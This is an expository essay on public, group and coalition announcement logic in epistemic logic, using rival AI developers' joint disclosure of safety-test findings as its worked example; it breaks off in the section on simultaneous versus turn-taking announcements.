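# Group announcements in epistemic logic as a model for joint safety disclosure by AI developers

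## Knowledge in groups and the effect of a public announcement

Public announcement logic is a formal theory of how people's knowledge changes when they all hear the same true statement at the same time. It belongs to epistemic logic, the branch of logic for reasoning about knowledge, and covers what each hearer learns about the world and about the other hearers. Two later extensions concern the speakers. Group announcement logic describes what a set of people can make known by speaking together, and coalition announcement logic describes what they can bring about regardless of what others say at the same time.

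The companies that build frontier AI models (developers, from here on) have a problem of this kind. A developer whose tests turn up a dangerous behaviour may want its rivals, the regulators and the public to know. It may also want each of them to know that the others know, since a rival that agrees to hold back a release will want to know that the others have the same reason to do so. The logic of announcements might help rival developers work out what they could achieve by speaking. Developers already issue some safety findings jointly, but no published work seems to apply these logics to what they do. The developer example below is therefore new, and the results about it are derived from published definitions.

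### Four possible worlds

Suppose that developers A and B have each tested their own model. Let p stand for "A's tests found a dangerous behaviour in its model" and q for the same statement about B. A knows whether p is true and B knows whether q is true, but neither has seen the other's results, and an outsider, C, has seen neither developer's results. There are four possible situations, which logicians call possible worlds. Each has a two-digit label, in which the first digit is 1 if p is true and 0 if it is false, and the second digit gives the same information about q. The actual world is 10, in which A found a dangerous behaviour and B did not.

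The worlds can be drawn as the corners of a square, with 11 and 10 along the top and 01 and 00 along the bottom. A can tell the top row from the bottom row, because p is true in one and false in the other, but cannot tell left from right. So a line marked A joins 11 to 10, and another joins 01 to 00. B can tell left from right but not top from bottom, so B's lines join 11 to 01 and 10 to 00. C cannot tell any of the worlds apart, so C's lines join all four corners.

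An epistemic model is a set of possible worlds, divided for each agent into groups of worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. Benzmüller and Reiche (2022), in *Automating Public Announcement Logic with Relativized Common Knowledge as a Fragment*, write it as a triple of worlds, relations between worlds, and a valuation, which specifies the facts that are true in each world. The division into groups builds in some idealisations, namely that agents know nothing false and always know whether they know something. Plaza (1989), in *Logics of public communications*, also allows the agents to know every truth of logic, so they never fail to draw a conclusion that follows from what they know.

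A further idealisation is that everyone knows the model itself, so C knows that A has run its tests and has the result. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, noticed the same assumption in his own set-up and argued that it loses no generality, because a fuller description of each world can include how each person came by their information. This is mathematically correct, but it requires a bigger model. To represent an outsider who doubts whether A ran any tests, the model needs extra worlds in which A ran none.

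### Four kinds of knowledge

An agent knows a statement if it is true at every world the agent cannot rule out. At world 10, A cannot rule out 11 or 10. Since p is true at both, A knows p, written K_a p. Since q is true only at 11, A does not know whether q is true. B cannot rule out 10 or 00, so B knows that q is false, written K_b ¬q, but does not know whether p is true. C cannot rule out any world, so C knows neither whether p is true nor whether q is true.

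For a group G, "the group knows" could mean several things. E_G φ means that everyone in G knows φ. D_G φ, distributed knowledge, means that φ follows from everything the members of G know, taken together; Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe it as what a person would know who knew everything that each member knows. C_G φ, common knowledge, is the strongest of them: everyone in G knows φ, everyone in G knows that everyone in G knows it, and so on without end. (The letter C on its own is the outsider. With a group attached it means common knowledge. N is the group of all three agents.)

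Aumann gave a finite test for common knowledge that avoids checking an endless list. A statement is common knowledge in G exactly when it is true at every world you can reach from the actual world by moving along the lines of anyone in G, in any number of steps. The tests for the other kinds of knowledge differ only in which worlds you check.

| Knowledge | Worlds to check from 10 | The most it yields about p and q |
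|---|---|---|
| K_a | 11, 10 | p |
| K_b | 10, 00 | not q |
| K_c | all four | nothing |
| E_{a,b} | 11, 10, 00 | p or not q |
| D_{a,b} and D_N | 10 | p and not q |
| C_{a,b} | all four | nothing |
| E_N and C_N | all four | nothing |

A and B both know "p or not q", A because p is true and B because q is false. But A cannot rule out 11, and in 11 B cannot rule out 01, where the statement is false. So A does not know that B knows the statement, and it is not common knowledge.

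A and B have distributed knowledge of which world is the actual one, because their combined information identifies it, though neither knows it alone. Halpern and Moses think of communication as moving a group up a hierarchy, with distributed knowledge at the bottom and common knowledge at the top. They call the step from distributed knowledge to explicit knowledge "fact discovery", and the step to common knowledge "fact publication". If A and B disclosed their two results to everyone at once, they would be doing both.

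### What an announcement does

A public announcement is a true statement that all agents receive at once, and it removes every world where the statement is false. The remaining worlds keep their facts, and each agent can tell apart exactly the same ones as before. The notation [ψ]φ means that if ψ is true, then φ is true after ψ is announced. If ψ is false, [ψ]φ is true whatever φ is, because nobody can truthfully announce ψ.

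Now let A announce p. This removes the bottom row of the square and leaves 11 and 10. C now knows p. B knows both results, because B's only line from 10 led to 00, which is gone. A learns nothing new about the facts and still cannot tell 11 from 10. All three also gain common knowledge of p in a single step, without working through each level of "everyone knows that everyone knows". No world where p is false remains, so no chain of lines, however long, can end at one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) gives the general theorem that any plain fact becomes common knowledge once someone announces it.

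The restriction to plain facts is needed because announcing a true statement can make it false. Suppose the announcement is "A's tests found a dangerous behaviour and the outsider does not know it". This is true at 10, but announcing it leaves 11 and 10, where C knows p, so the statement is now false. Logicians call such statements Moore sentences. Statements built only from facts and people's knowledge, with no claim about anyone's ignorance, do not become false when announced.

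The effect of an announcement also depends on who makes it. The source in this logic is usually anonymous, as van Ditmarsch (2020) points out in *To Be Announced*, so a statement by an agent inside the model has to be represented as "the agent knows this". Plaza's original account already did this: when an agent communicates a message, the hearers delete the worlds where that agent does not know the message to be true. The two readings agree for A's announcement of p, because A knows p wherever p is true. They differ for "p or not q". An anonymous announcement of this statement deletes only 01, but A's announcement also deletes 00, because A has no information about q and could know the statement only by knowing p. A developer that tried to hedge with this sentence would therefore disclose its finding. If B made the same statement, the hearers would learn that q is false.

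### Telling people one at a time

Suppose A calls B and then C and tells each p in confidence, instead of announcing it. Both learn p, so everyone knows it, but neither knows whether A has also called the other.

We can model this by adding to each world a record of who received a call and allowing calls only in worlds where p is true. B cannot rule out a world in which p is true and only B's phone rang. In that world C, who has heard nothing, cannot rule out 00. Two steps along the lines therefore lead from the actual world to one where p is false. B does not know that C knows p, and C does not know that B knows it, so p is not common knowledge. If A rang back and told each of them that the other knows p, that would add one level of knowledge, but neither would know whether the other had received the second call.

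In that story, B and C at least suspect that there may have been other calls. If C doesn't suspect this when A rings B, C ends up with a false belief about B. A division into groups of indistinguishable worlds cannot represent that belief, because C no longer considers the actual world possible. Baltag, Moss and Solecki deal with such cases in *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions* by adding a second diagram, an action structure, which lists the communications that may have taken place and shows which of them each agent thinks possible. A public announcement is the simplest action structure, with one event that everybody recognises.

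Halpern and Moses use the muddy children puzzle to argue that this can matter even to people who only want the fact. Suppose two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees the other's mud but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both answer no. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have answered yes. She concludes that she is muddy, Bob reasons the same way about himself, and both answer yes the second time. Without the father's statement, they would keep answering no forever. Halpern and Moses add that telling each child privately "would have been of no help at all".

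The same thing can happen with the developers. Suppose an auditor who has read both sets of results announces "p or not q", which A and B each knew already. The announcement deletes only 01. A then says publicly that it does not know what B's tests found. Before the auditor's announcement, this statement would have deleted no worlds, since A is ignorant of q in all four. Now it deletes 00, because with 01 gone, A would know in 00 that q is false. Only 11 and 10 remain, so A's statement about B's tests has made A's own finding, p, common knowledge.

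In an example from Aumann's paper, two people start with the same four equally likely states but have different information, so one puts the chance of an event at 1/2 and the other at 1/3. Each knows the other's figure, yet they can keep disagreeing without any error of reasoning because the second person is not sure that the first knows his figure. Two developers that have privately swapped estimates of how likely a model is to misbehave could be in the same position. Aumann proved that people who start with the same probabilities cannot disagree like this once their figures are common knowledge. The theorem assumes equal starting probabilities, and Aumann conceded that people who respect each other's opinions and still "disagree heartily" are some evidence against this assumption, though not conclusive evidence.

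### Where the theory came from

Jaakko Hintikka proposed the modern logic of knowledge in 1962. Common knowledge reached philosophy through David Lewis, who argued in *Convention* (1969) that people who follow a convention need it. Each person must expect the others to conform, and must also expect the others to have the same expectation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), the sociologist Morris Friedell had already analyzed the concept mathematically in a 1967 technical report. Lewis later called the term "unfortunate" because his account did not guarantee that what people shared in this way was knowledge, or even true. Economists adopted the partition-based definition from Aumann's four-page paper of 1976.

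The work described so far dealt with knowledge that does not change. In a 1989 paper for a conference poster session, Plaza added acts of communication to the logical language itself, though he did not use the word "announcement". In 1998 Baltag and colleagues extended the method from public statements to private and partly overheard ones.

### Working out the effect in advance

The most useful law in Plaza's system connects knowledge after an announcement with knowledge before it. In current notation it reads:

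[ψ]K_a φ ↔ (ψ → K_a[ψ]φ)

Under the reduction axiom for knowledge, an agent A will know φ after a truthful announcement of ψ exactly when, if ψ is true, A already knows that φ would hold after such an announcement. In other words, after hearing a statement, an agent knows exactly what it could have foreseen would be true once someone truthfully made the statement.

Before A speaks, B does not know p, because it cannot rule out either of two worlds, 10 and 00. Of these, only 10 allows a truthful announcement of p, so B can already reason that on hearing p it would know both results. C can foresee less because it also cannot rule out 11, where A could truthfully announce p but q is true. C will therefore learn about A's model from the announcement, but nothing about B's.

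Similar laws cover plain facts, "not" and "and". Applying these laws removes the announcements from a formula layer by layer, until only a statement about present knowledge is left. But Baltag and colleagues proved that some claims of the form "after an announcement of p, q is common knowledge" have no equivalent without announcements, so checking them requires updating the model and inspecting the result. This is no great obstacle in practice, because the time needed to check a formula against a given model grows only polynomially with the sizes of the two. Benzmüller and Reiche have also encoded the logic in a general-purpose proof assistant, which then automatically solved a puzzle related to the muddy children puzzle.

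### What the update takes for granted

For a single announcement, the developers can compute the exact answer to their question beforehand. This assumes that the statement is true, that everyone hears it at once, that making it has no drawbacks for the speaker, and that the speaker is willing to make it.

In this theory, a public announcement must be true. Plaza admits only communications in which the speaker knows the message, and van Ditmarsch adds that sincerity is not the requirement, since a sincere speaker can be wrong. The hearers must also accept the announcement without question, or they would have no reason to delete any worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes these assumptions as unrealistic in many everyday situations. The theory does not cover a developer that declares its model safe after its tests have found otherwise.

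In public announcement logic, "public" means that everyone hears the announcement at once. A report that people read on different days, or that some never open, is not clearly public in this sense.

The model does not represent the costs of disclosure, such as lost customers or lawsuits, because the update only deletes worlds and leaves every fact unchanged. It also does not represent whether A is willing to disclose. The formula [p]C_N p is true at world 10 whether A publishes its finding or withholds it, because the formula describes only what would follow if the announcement took place. In the example, A might prefer to withhold its finding because, after the announcement, B would know both companies' results while A would still know only its own.

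## What a group can make known by speaking together

The laws of public announcement logic give the result of announcing a given statement. A developer deciding what to publish starts instead from the result it wants, such as C knowing p, and has to find a statement that would produce it, if one exists.

Balbiani, Baltag and colleagues added an operator for this in *‘Knowable’ as ‘known after an announcement’* (2008). In their logic, ◇φ is true at a world if some statement is true there and announcing it would make φ true. The statement can't contain ◇, because that would make the definition circular. At world 10, ◇K_c p is true, since C would know p after p was announced. At 00, ◇K_c ¬p is true instead. So whichever world is actual, C would learn whether p is true from some announcement, but which announcement is needed depends on the world.

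The operator does not specify who is speaking. At 10 it allows the statement "exactly one of the two developers found a dangerous behaviour", which deletes 11 and 00, so C learns that one developer has such a finding but not which one. Neither A nor B knows that this statement is true, so neither could make it. It would have to come from someone who has read both sets of results, such as the auditor. The operator even allows true statements that nobody in the model knows to be true. To work out what A and B can make known themselves, we need to require that each speaker knows their statement is true.

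### Speakers can only say what they know

Group announcement logic does this. Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch (2008), in *Coalitions and Announcements*, introduced it, and *Group announcement logic* (2010) gave it a full treatment. The formula ⟨G⟩φ means that the members of G can each say something they know, at the same moment and with the others silent, so that φ then holds. Formally:

⟨G⟩φ is true at s ⇔ there are statements ψ_i, one for each i in G, such that ⟨⋀_{i∈G} K_i ψ_i⟩φ is true at s

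Here ⟨ψ⟩φ means that ψ is true and that φ holds once everyone has heard ψ. If G consists of A and B, the joint announcement is K_a ψ_a ∧ K_b ψ_b. The K in front of each statement means that the speaker knows it and isn't guessing. In these models, whatever an agent knows is true, so everything the speakers announce is true.

The K also limits what each speaker can delete. A knows ψ at a world only if ψ is true at every world that A cannot tell from it. So K_a ψ is either true throughout a row of the square or false throughout it, and A's announcement keeps or deletes each row as a whole. A cannot delete the row that contains the actual world. Whatever A says at 10, then, it either deletes the bottom row or deletes nothing. In the same way, B either deletes the left column (11 and 01) or deletes nothing. C cannot tell any of the worlds apart and can never delete one. That leaves four possible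 results of a joint announcement by A and B:

| A says | B says | Worlds left | Common knowledge among all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | all four | nothing about p or q |
| p | nothing | 11, 10 | p |
| nothing | not q | 10, 00 | not q |
| p | not q | 10 | p and not q |

A member of G may stay silent, since silence counts as announcing something trivially true. Agents outside G hear the announcement but cannot contribute to it.

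The table shows that A alone can make p common knowledge, so ⟨a⟩C_N p is true at 10. Nothing A says eliminates 11, so A alone cannot reveal that q is false, and ⟨a⟩K_c ¬q is false. A and B together can make both facts common knowledge, so ⟨a,b⟩C_N(p ∧ ¬q) is true. Van Ditmarsch works through the same square without the outsider and gets the corresponding results.

The table also shows that A and B cannot tell C that exactly one of them found a dangerous behaviour without revealing which one, because the only joint announcement that deletes both 11 and 00 also deletes 01. The auditor could tell C only that much, although it has no more information than A and B combined.

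Hiding the speaker's name would not help much. *Anonymous Public Announcements* (2025) sets out a logic in which the hearers do not know who spoke, and notes that if only two agents know a statement, the one who kept quiet can tell that the other made it. An announcement counts as safe in this logic only if at least three agents know the statement. A could not safely report p anonymously, because nobody else is in a position to know it.

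### Why the new question is harder

The laws described earlier can remove a particular announcement from a formula, but Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch proved that no such laws can remove ⟨G⟩. This is because whether a group can reach a goal may depend on facts that the goal does not mention.

Their example fits the two developers. Suppose the auditor wants B to know p without A knowing that B knows it. At 10, the auditor can announce "p or q", which deletes only 00. B knows that q is false and concludes that p is true. A cannot rule out 11, where B would know that q is true and would learn nothing about p from the announcement. So A does not know whether B has found out. Without q, the auditor could only announce p or say nothing, and neither would achieve the goal. The auditor therefore needs a statement involving q, even though the goal is only about knowledge of p.

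Van Ditmarsch reports that checking a formula with ⟨G⟩ against a given model is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means the time may grow exponentially, whereas for a particular announcement it grows only polynomially. *The Undecidability of Quantified Announcements* (2024) proves that no algorithm can decide for every formula with ⟨G⟩ whether some model makes it true.

### The limit set by distributed knowledge

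For one important kind of goal, there is a shortcut. Suppose that p is any plain fact, that G has at least one member, and that the model is finite and contains no duplicate worlds. Then

⟨G⟩C_N p holds exactly when D_G p holds.

A group can make a fact common knowledge among everyone exactly when the fact follows from the members' combined knowledge. Two worlds are duplicates if the same facts hold at both and everybody's knowledge is the same at both, at every level, so that no statement is true at one and false at the other. The four-world square has no duplicate worlds.

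*Logics with Group Announcements and Distributed Knowledge* (Ågotnes, Alechina and Galimullin, 2021) proves a result close to one half of this equivalence. The equivalence itself is derived here from that paper's definitions, with common knowledge added to the language. *Quantified Announcements and Common Knowledge* (Galimullin and Ågotnes) studies that extension.

A group's announcements can convey no more than its distributed knowledge. To see why, suppose that the members of G make an announcement at world s, after which p is common knowledge. Let t be any world that no member of G can tell from s.

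1. Each member i knew its own statement ψ_i at s. Since i cannot tell t from s, i also knows ψ_i at t.
2. The joint announcement is therefore true at t, and t survives.
3. The members of G still cannot tell t from s, so t is reachable from s. Since p is now common knowledge, p is true at t.
4. Announcements do not change plain facts, so p was true at t all along.

This applies to every world that no member of G can distinguish from s, which is what D_G p means. The undecidability proof relies on the first two steps for a single speaker, who can never rule out a world that she cannot distinguish from the actual one.

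Now suppose that D_G p holds at s. Because the model is finite and has no duplicates, each world has a description that is true only there. Let each member of G announce that the actual world fits one of the descriptions of the worlds it cannot rule out. This is the most informative statement that the member knows to be true. The worlds that remain after these announcements are exactly those that no member of G can distinguish from s. By assumption, p is true at all of them. A fact that is true at every remaining world is common knowledge among outsiders as well as members, so ⟨G⟩C_N p holds.

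For a single speaker, distributed knowledge is the same as individual knowledge. A does not know that q is false, so A cannot reveal it.

The equivalence fails for statements about knowledge. At 10, A can make "C knows p" common knowledge by announcing p, but nobody knew beforehand that C knew p, because it was false. Distributed knowledge is still enough for any positive goal, meaning one that requires only facts and knowledge, never anyone's ignorance, but it is no longer necessary. Without restrictions on the statement or the model, there is no general connection between distributed knowledge and what a group can make known. Ågotnes and colleagues had expected a general law linking ⟨G⟩ to D_G, but they found that a complete set of axioms for the combined logic needs no axiom connecting the two.

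### When the evidence has no name

The condition about duplicate worlds rules out a situation that could arise in practice. Suppose A's model has one of two faults, B's model also has one of the two, and each developer knows only its own model's fault. Let p now stand for "the two models have the same fault". Together, the developers know whether p is true. But suppose the language has no words for the faults themselves, only for whether they match.

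A then has nothing useful to say. It knows which fault its own model has, but the situation in which both models have the first fault looks exactly like the one in which both have the second, as far as this language can describe them. The two situations in which the faults differ are indistinguishable too. Anything that A can truthfully say is true whichever fault its model has, and the same goes for B. So p stays unknown, although the two developers have distributed knowledge of it. Ågotnes and colleagues use a model of exactly this shape to show that the equivalence needs its condition. (The story about faults is an addition.)

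Adding a name for each fault removes the duplicates and restores the equivalence. If two developers test for different things and describe their results in their own terms, they may need to agree on a vocabulary before a joint statement can convey their combined knowledge.

In *Learning What Others Know*, Baltag and Smets (2021) avoid the difficulty by modelling communication without sentences. They observe that expressing everything an agent knows may take a huge formula, and that sometimes no formula can express it. So they treat "sharing all you know" as an action in itself, like giving someone access to a database. In the example, A and B could open their test records to everyone, and readers could compare the faults without having a name for either.

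### Pooling evidence does not add to it

Joint disclosure can establish facts that no single developer knew. Suppose exactly one of two developers has found a dangerous behaviour, and each knows only its own result. Neither knows that exactly one of them found it, but they have distributed knowledge of this fact because their combined results imply it. It becomes common knowledge once both publish.

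Let r stand for "the two models would behave dangerously if they worked together", and suppose that nobody has tested this. Each of the four worlds splits into two, one where r is true and one where it is false, and no agent can tell the two apart. Neither r nor its negation is therefore distributed knowledge in any group. By the equivalence, no joint statement can make either of them common knowledge, even if every developer takes part and shares everything it knows, so someone has to run a test to find out whether r is true.

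With Balbiani and colleagues' operator, by contrast, ◇C_N r is true if r is true, because the operator covers every true statement, including those that nobody knows. Van Ditmarsch notes that a public announcement can be an event that everyone observes instead of something someone says. An announcement of r is best thought of as an event of this kind, a new test that everyone watches.

The equivalence also implies that adding a member never shrinks the range of facts a group can publish, because a larger group has at least as much distributed knowledge as a smaller one. But the new member extends that range only if it has evidence that the others lack. C has no such evidence, so a disclosure by A, B and C could reveal no more than one by A and B.

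### Truths that an announcement destroys

A group's distributed knowledge of a sentence does not guarantee that the group can make it known. Moore sentences, such as "p, and C does not know p", become false when announced. At 10 this sentence is true and A knows it, but no announcement can make C know it, because C would have to know both p and that it does not know p.

Balbiani and colleagues took up this example because of an argument Frederic Fitch published in 1963. If some truth is currently unknown, then "this is true and nobody knows it" is also a truth, and it can never become known. So either every truth is already known or some truths are unknowable. Reading "knowable" as "known after some announcement" makes this conclusion less troubling. As van Ditmarsch explains, for any statement there is an announcement after which an agent knows whether the statement is true. For instance,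 once C has heard the Moore sentence, C knows that it is false.

Developers face a practical difficulty because some true descriptions of who knows what become false when published. A might want B to know that A has a finding that the outsider, C, doesn't know about, but A cannot achieve this with a public statement. To inform B of p, A has to delete 00, which removes the whole bottom row, and then C knows p too.

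### One statement or several

Developers seldom publish at the same moment, but a single joint statement could achieve anything they could achieve by taking turns and responding to one another. Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch proved this result, which they write as ⟨G⟩⟨G⟩φ → ⟨G⟩φ. The formula means that if two rounds of announcements by G would achieve φ, then so would some single round.

The proof depends on the point about rows and columns. Each time A speaks, it keeps or deletes whole groups of worlds that it could not tell apart at the start, or whatever the other speakers have left of those groups. So after any number of rounds, A has only selected from its original groups. It could have announced that selection at the start, because it already knew everything it was going to reveal. In Van Ditmarsch's version for different groups of speakers, an announcement by G followed by one by H can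 do no more than a joint announcement by both.

The single round may require different statements from those made in sequence. Suppose that B first announces that q is false, which leaves 10 and 00. A knows p, so it now knows that the actual world is 10, and it announces that exactly one of the two developers found a dangerous behaviour. This deletes 00. The two could not have made these statements at the same time, because A did not know that its statement was true until B had spoken. But A could have announced p while B announced "not q", with the same result.

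Two statements can also be true when made together but not when made one after the other. A can say p at the same moment as B says "I don't know what A's tests found". If A speaks first, B can no longer truthfully say this.

The theorem guarantees that a single round exists but does not provide a way to find it. Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch could write down the merged statement for one speaker, but said they did not know the formulas for several speakers. Even when a suitable combination of statements exists, the speakers may be unable to know that they have chosen it.

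They illustrate this with the Russian cards problem. From a pack numbered 0 to 6, Anne draws 0, 1 and 2, Bill draws 3, 4 and 5, and Cath gets 6. Anne and Bill want to learn each other's cards by speaking openly, without Cath learning who holds any card but her own. Anne can say that her hand is one of 012, 034, 056, 135 or 246. Bill holds a card from every hand except the first, so he knows that Anne has 012, and he replies that Cath has 6. Anne now knows Bill's cards. Cath can rule out the two hands that contain 6, but 012, 034 and 135 remain. Each of the other six cards is in at least one of these hands and missing from at least one, so Cath can't tell whether Anne or Bill holds it.

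As the theorem implies, one round would be enough. Bill could say that his hand is 345, 125 or 024 while Anne reads her list. But he would have to speak before hearing the list, and Anne might just as well have chosen 012, 035, 046, 134 and 256. In that case, the same statement from Bill would have let Cath work out the entire deal. Taking turns lets Bill fit his statement to Anne's, though it does not widen the range of possible results.

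### Knowing that something would work, and knowing what

Being able to bring something about is therefore different from knowing how to do it, and Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch distinguish three cases. In the weakest, the speaker has the ability without knowing it. In state 10, A can make B know "p and not q" by announcing p. But A cannot rule out state 11, where B would learn something else, so A does not know it has this ability.

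In the second case, the speaker knows that some announcement would work but does not know which. Suppose that reproducing A's dangerous behaviour takes a particular prompt and a particular software setting. A knows both. B and C each know a different one, but A does not know who knows which. A wants C, but not B, to be able to reproduce the behaviour. If C has the prompt, A should publish the setting, which B already has. If C has the setting, A should publish the prompt. If A chooses wrongly, B will be able to reproduce the behaviour and C still will not.

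Rewording the statement would not help, because any version that is useful to C in the first situation must let anyone who has the prompt work out the setting, and in the second situation B has the prompt. So A knows that a suitable announcement exists, which philosophers call knowledge *de dicto*, but there is no announcement that A knows to be suitable, which would be knowledge *de re*. Knowledge *de re*, the third and strongest case, always implies knowledge *de dicto*, but the example shows that the converse is false.

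This difficulty arises only when the goal includes somebody's ignorance. Any announcement A makes leaves all the worlds A cannot rule out, and if A says everything it knows, only those worlds remain. Deleting worlds never undoes a positive goal, meaning one that requires nobody's ignorance. It follows from the definitions that, at least in finite models without duplicates, if anything A could say would achieve a positive goal, saying everything would too. The same reasoning covers a group whose members all say everything they know. Developers who want to inform people therefore need to calculate what to announce only when they also want to hold something back, such as a trade secret or instructions for misuse.

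For a group, it also matters who knows which announcement would work. Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch list several possibilities, drawn from earlier work on strategy. It may be common knowledge in the group, or every member may know it separately. A leader may know it and tell the rest. Or the members may have only distributed knowledge of it, so they have to pool what they know to work out what to say. Even common knowledge may not be enough. If A and B both want exactly one of their results to become public, it is common knowledge that either could publish while the other keeps quiet. Unless they agree on who will publish, both may do so, or neither.

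### Talking privately first

This gives developers a reason to talk among themselves before they speak in public, if they are willing. Ågotnes and colleagues model such a conversation with an operator they call resolution. Group members share everything they know with one another, and outsiders see this happening but do not hear what anyone says. No worlds disappear, but each member can now tell apart any two worlds that at least one member could tell apart before.

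Private conversation and public announcement can each produce a result that the other cannot. After A and B talk privately, B knows p and C does not. No public statement by A, B or both could have brought this about. But C learns nothing about p or q from the conversation, and would have learned that p is true from a single public statement by A.

A private conversation followed by a public announcement can do more than announcements alone. Suppose A and B talk privately at world 10 and both learn which world is actual. Either of them can now announce that exactly one of the two developers found a dangerous behaviour, because each now knows it. The announcement leaves only worlds 10 and 01, so C learns that there is one such finding but not whose it is. Before the conversation, only the auditor could have announced this. The conversation doesn't change which plain facts A and B can make common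 knowledge, because it doesn't change their distributed knowledge of those facts, but it does let them publish part of that knowledge and withhold the rest.

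## What a group can force, and what it can keep secret, when others also speak

The operator ⟨G⟩ covers only cases where everyone outside G stays silent, but A can't control what B announces. If one of A's plans works only while B is silent, A would want to know that before relying on it.

Coalition announcement logic, which Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch introduced alongside group announcement logic, drops this assumption. The formula ⟨[G]⟩φ means that the members of G can speak so that φ holds whatever the other agents truthfully say at the same moment. Formally:

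⟨[G]⟩φ is true at s ⇔ there are statements ψ_i, one for each i in G, such that ⋀_{i∈G} K_i ψ_i is true at s and, for all statements χ_j, one for each j outside G, [⋀_{i∈G} K_i ψ_i ∧ ⋀_{j∉G} K_j χ_j]φ is true at s

As before, the members of G choose statements they know, but their choice must work against every combination of statements from the others. Combinations that the others could not truthfully make do not matter, because [ψ]φ is true whenever ψ is false.

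There are infinitely many statements to consider, but in a finite model without duplicate worlds they come down to a finite number of choices. Galimullin, Alechina and van Ditmarsch, in *Model Checking for Coalition Announcement Logic*, call these choices strategies. An agent's strategy is to keep some of the groups of worlds that it cannot tell apart, always including the group that contains the actual world. At 10, A and B have two strategies each and C has only one, so the four results of a joint announcement can be laid out as a small game:

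| | B says nothing | B says "not q" |
|---|---|---|
| A says nothing | all four worlds | 10, 00 |
| A says p | 11, 10 | 10 |

⟨a⟩φ is true when φ holds in some cell of the left-hand column. ⟨[a]⟩φ is true when φ holds in both cells of some row.

Suppose A does not want C to learn that B's model came out clean. If B stays silent, A can achieve this by saying nothing, so ⟨a⟩¬K_c ¬q is true. However, C knows that q is false in both cells of the right-hand column, and B can always bring about one of those cells, so ⟨[a]⟩¬K_c ¬q is false. Van Ditmarsch uses the same square to show that A cannot guarantee that it will itself remain ignorant of B's result.

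If group G can force φ, group H can force χ, and the two groups have no member in common, then together they can force both, because each group's statement works whatever the other group says. The same need not hold for outcomes that each group can achieve when the other is silent. For example, A can leave C ignorant of q if B is silent, and B can tell C that q is false if A is silent, but they cannot do both at once. Van Ditmarsch lists the rule for forced outcomes among the laws that coalition announcement logic shares with coalition logic, Marc Pauly's general theory of what groups of players can bring about.

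### Facts that nobody can take back

A can force common knowledge of p. If A announces p, both cells in the bottom row contain only worlds where p is true, so B's choice makes no difference. The same holds for every positive goal:

If φ is positive, ⟨[G]⟩φ holds exactly when ⟨G⟩φ holds.

If G has an announcement that achieves a goal whatever the others say, the same announcement works when they say nothing. This is true of any goal. The converse holds for positive goals, such as common knowledge of a fact. If G has an announcement that achieves a positive goal φ while the others are silent, then the others can only delete more worlds by speaking too, and they cannot delete the actual world because they speak truthfully. Deleting worlds never undoes a positive goal, so φ still holds.

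This follows directly from the definitions. Galimullin and colleagues also prove that, in finite models without duplicates, G can force any positive goal it could achieve by fitting its statement to what the others say. So for positive goals in these models, G gains nothing from knowing in advance what the others will say.

Together with the equivalence for group announcements, this means that, under the same conditions, a group can force common knowledge of a plain fact exactly when the group has distributed knowledge of it. Developers that together hold the evidence of a danger can publish it without anyone else's cooperation. A rival can withhold its own evidence by staying out of the joint statement, but this does not weaken the evidence the others publish.

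This conclusion depends heavily on what the logic lets outsiders do. At 10, B can reveal that its own tests were clean or reveal nothing. It cannot deny p, because it does not know p to be false. A real competitor could deny p anyway, call A's tests unrepresentative, or suggest that A is exaggerating to get stricter rules for everybody. C might then stop being sure of p. To represent C's doubts, the model would have to restore worlds that A's announcement removed, and no announcement in this logic can do that. Modelling false claims therefore requires a different theory. True statements can also do harm that the logic does not represent. For example, B could publish five hundred pages of accurate but irrelevant test results on the same day, and C might never read A's report.

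### Which secrets a coalition can guard

If the goal is that somebody stays ignorant of a fact, more speech can only hurt. The best thing G can do is say nothing, and the worst thing the others can do is say everything they know. This leads to a simple test, again derived from the definitions. In a finite model without duplicates, and for a plain fact p,

⟨[G]⟩¬K_c p holds exactly when D_H p is false, where H consists of C and everyone outside G.

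G can keep a fact p from C exactly when p does not follow from the combined knowledge of C and the agents outside G. If p does follow, the agents outside G can each say all they know, and C can combine this with its own knowledge to conclude that p is true. Otherwise, C cannot rule out a world where p is false, even after those agents have said everything they know.

At 10, B and C together know that q is false, so A cannot keep this from C. Even together they do not know p, so A can keep its own finding from C by staying silent.

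*Coalition and Group Announcement Logic* (Galimullin and Alechina, 2018) illustrates the point with three people on a train. Cath has just woken up and does not know whether they have passed Manchester. Ann and Bob know that they have not. Ann and Bob together can keep Cath from finding out, but Ann and Cath together cannot, because Bob may tell her.

So a coalition that wants to guard a secret has to include everyone who knows it. It may also have to include people who each hold only a piece of the evidence, since together they can give the secret away. If a contractor has A's test results, A can no longer guarantee C's ignorance without the contractor. A confidentiality agreement in effect brings the contractor into the coalition.

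A speaker who wants the hearers to learn one thing but not another must disclose only part of what she knows. Galimullin and colleagues give an example with two bidders, each of whom has 5, 10 or 15 pounds and does not know how much the other has. One bidder has 15 and wants to bid 10. She wants her rival to learn that she has at least 10, but not the exact amount. If she announces that she has at least 10, six of the nine possible worlds remain. Whatever her rival says about his own money, he still cannot tell whether she has 10 or 15. She can therefore force the outcome she wants.

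A developer that graded its findings as "none", "minor" or "serious" could do the same by announcing that it had found something at least minor. No rival without access to its tests could then reveal whether the grade was "minor" or "serious".

### Speaking at once and speaking in turn

Companies usually read each other's statements before they respond, whereas in coalition announcement logic everyone speaks at the same moment. Logicians conjectured that this makes no difference:

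⟨[G]⟩φ ↔ ⟨G⟩[N∖G]φ

Here N∖G is everyone outside G, and [N∖G]φ means that φ holds after anything they can jointly announce. So the right-hand side means that G can make an announcement such that φ holds whatever the others announce in reply.

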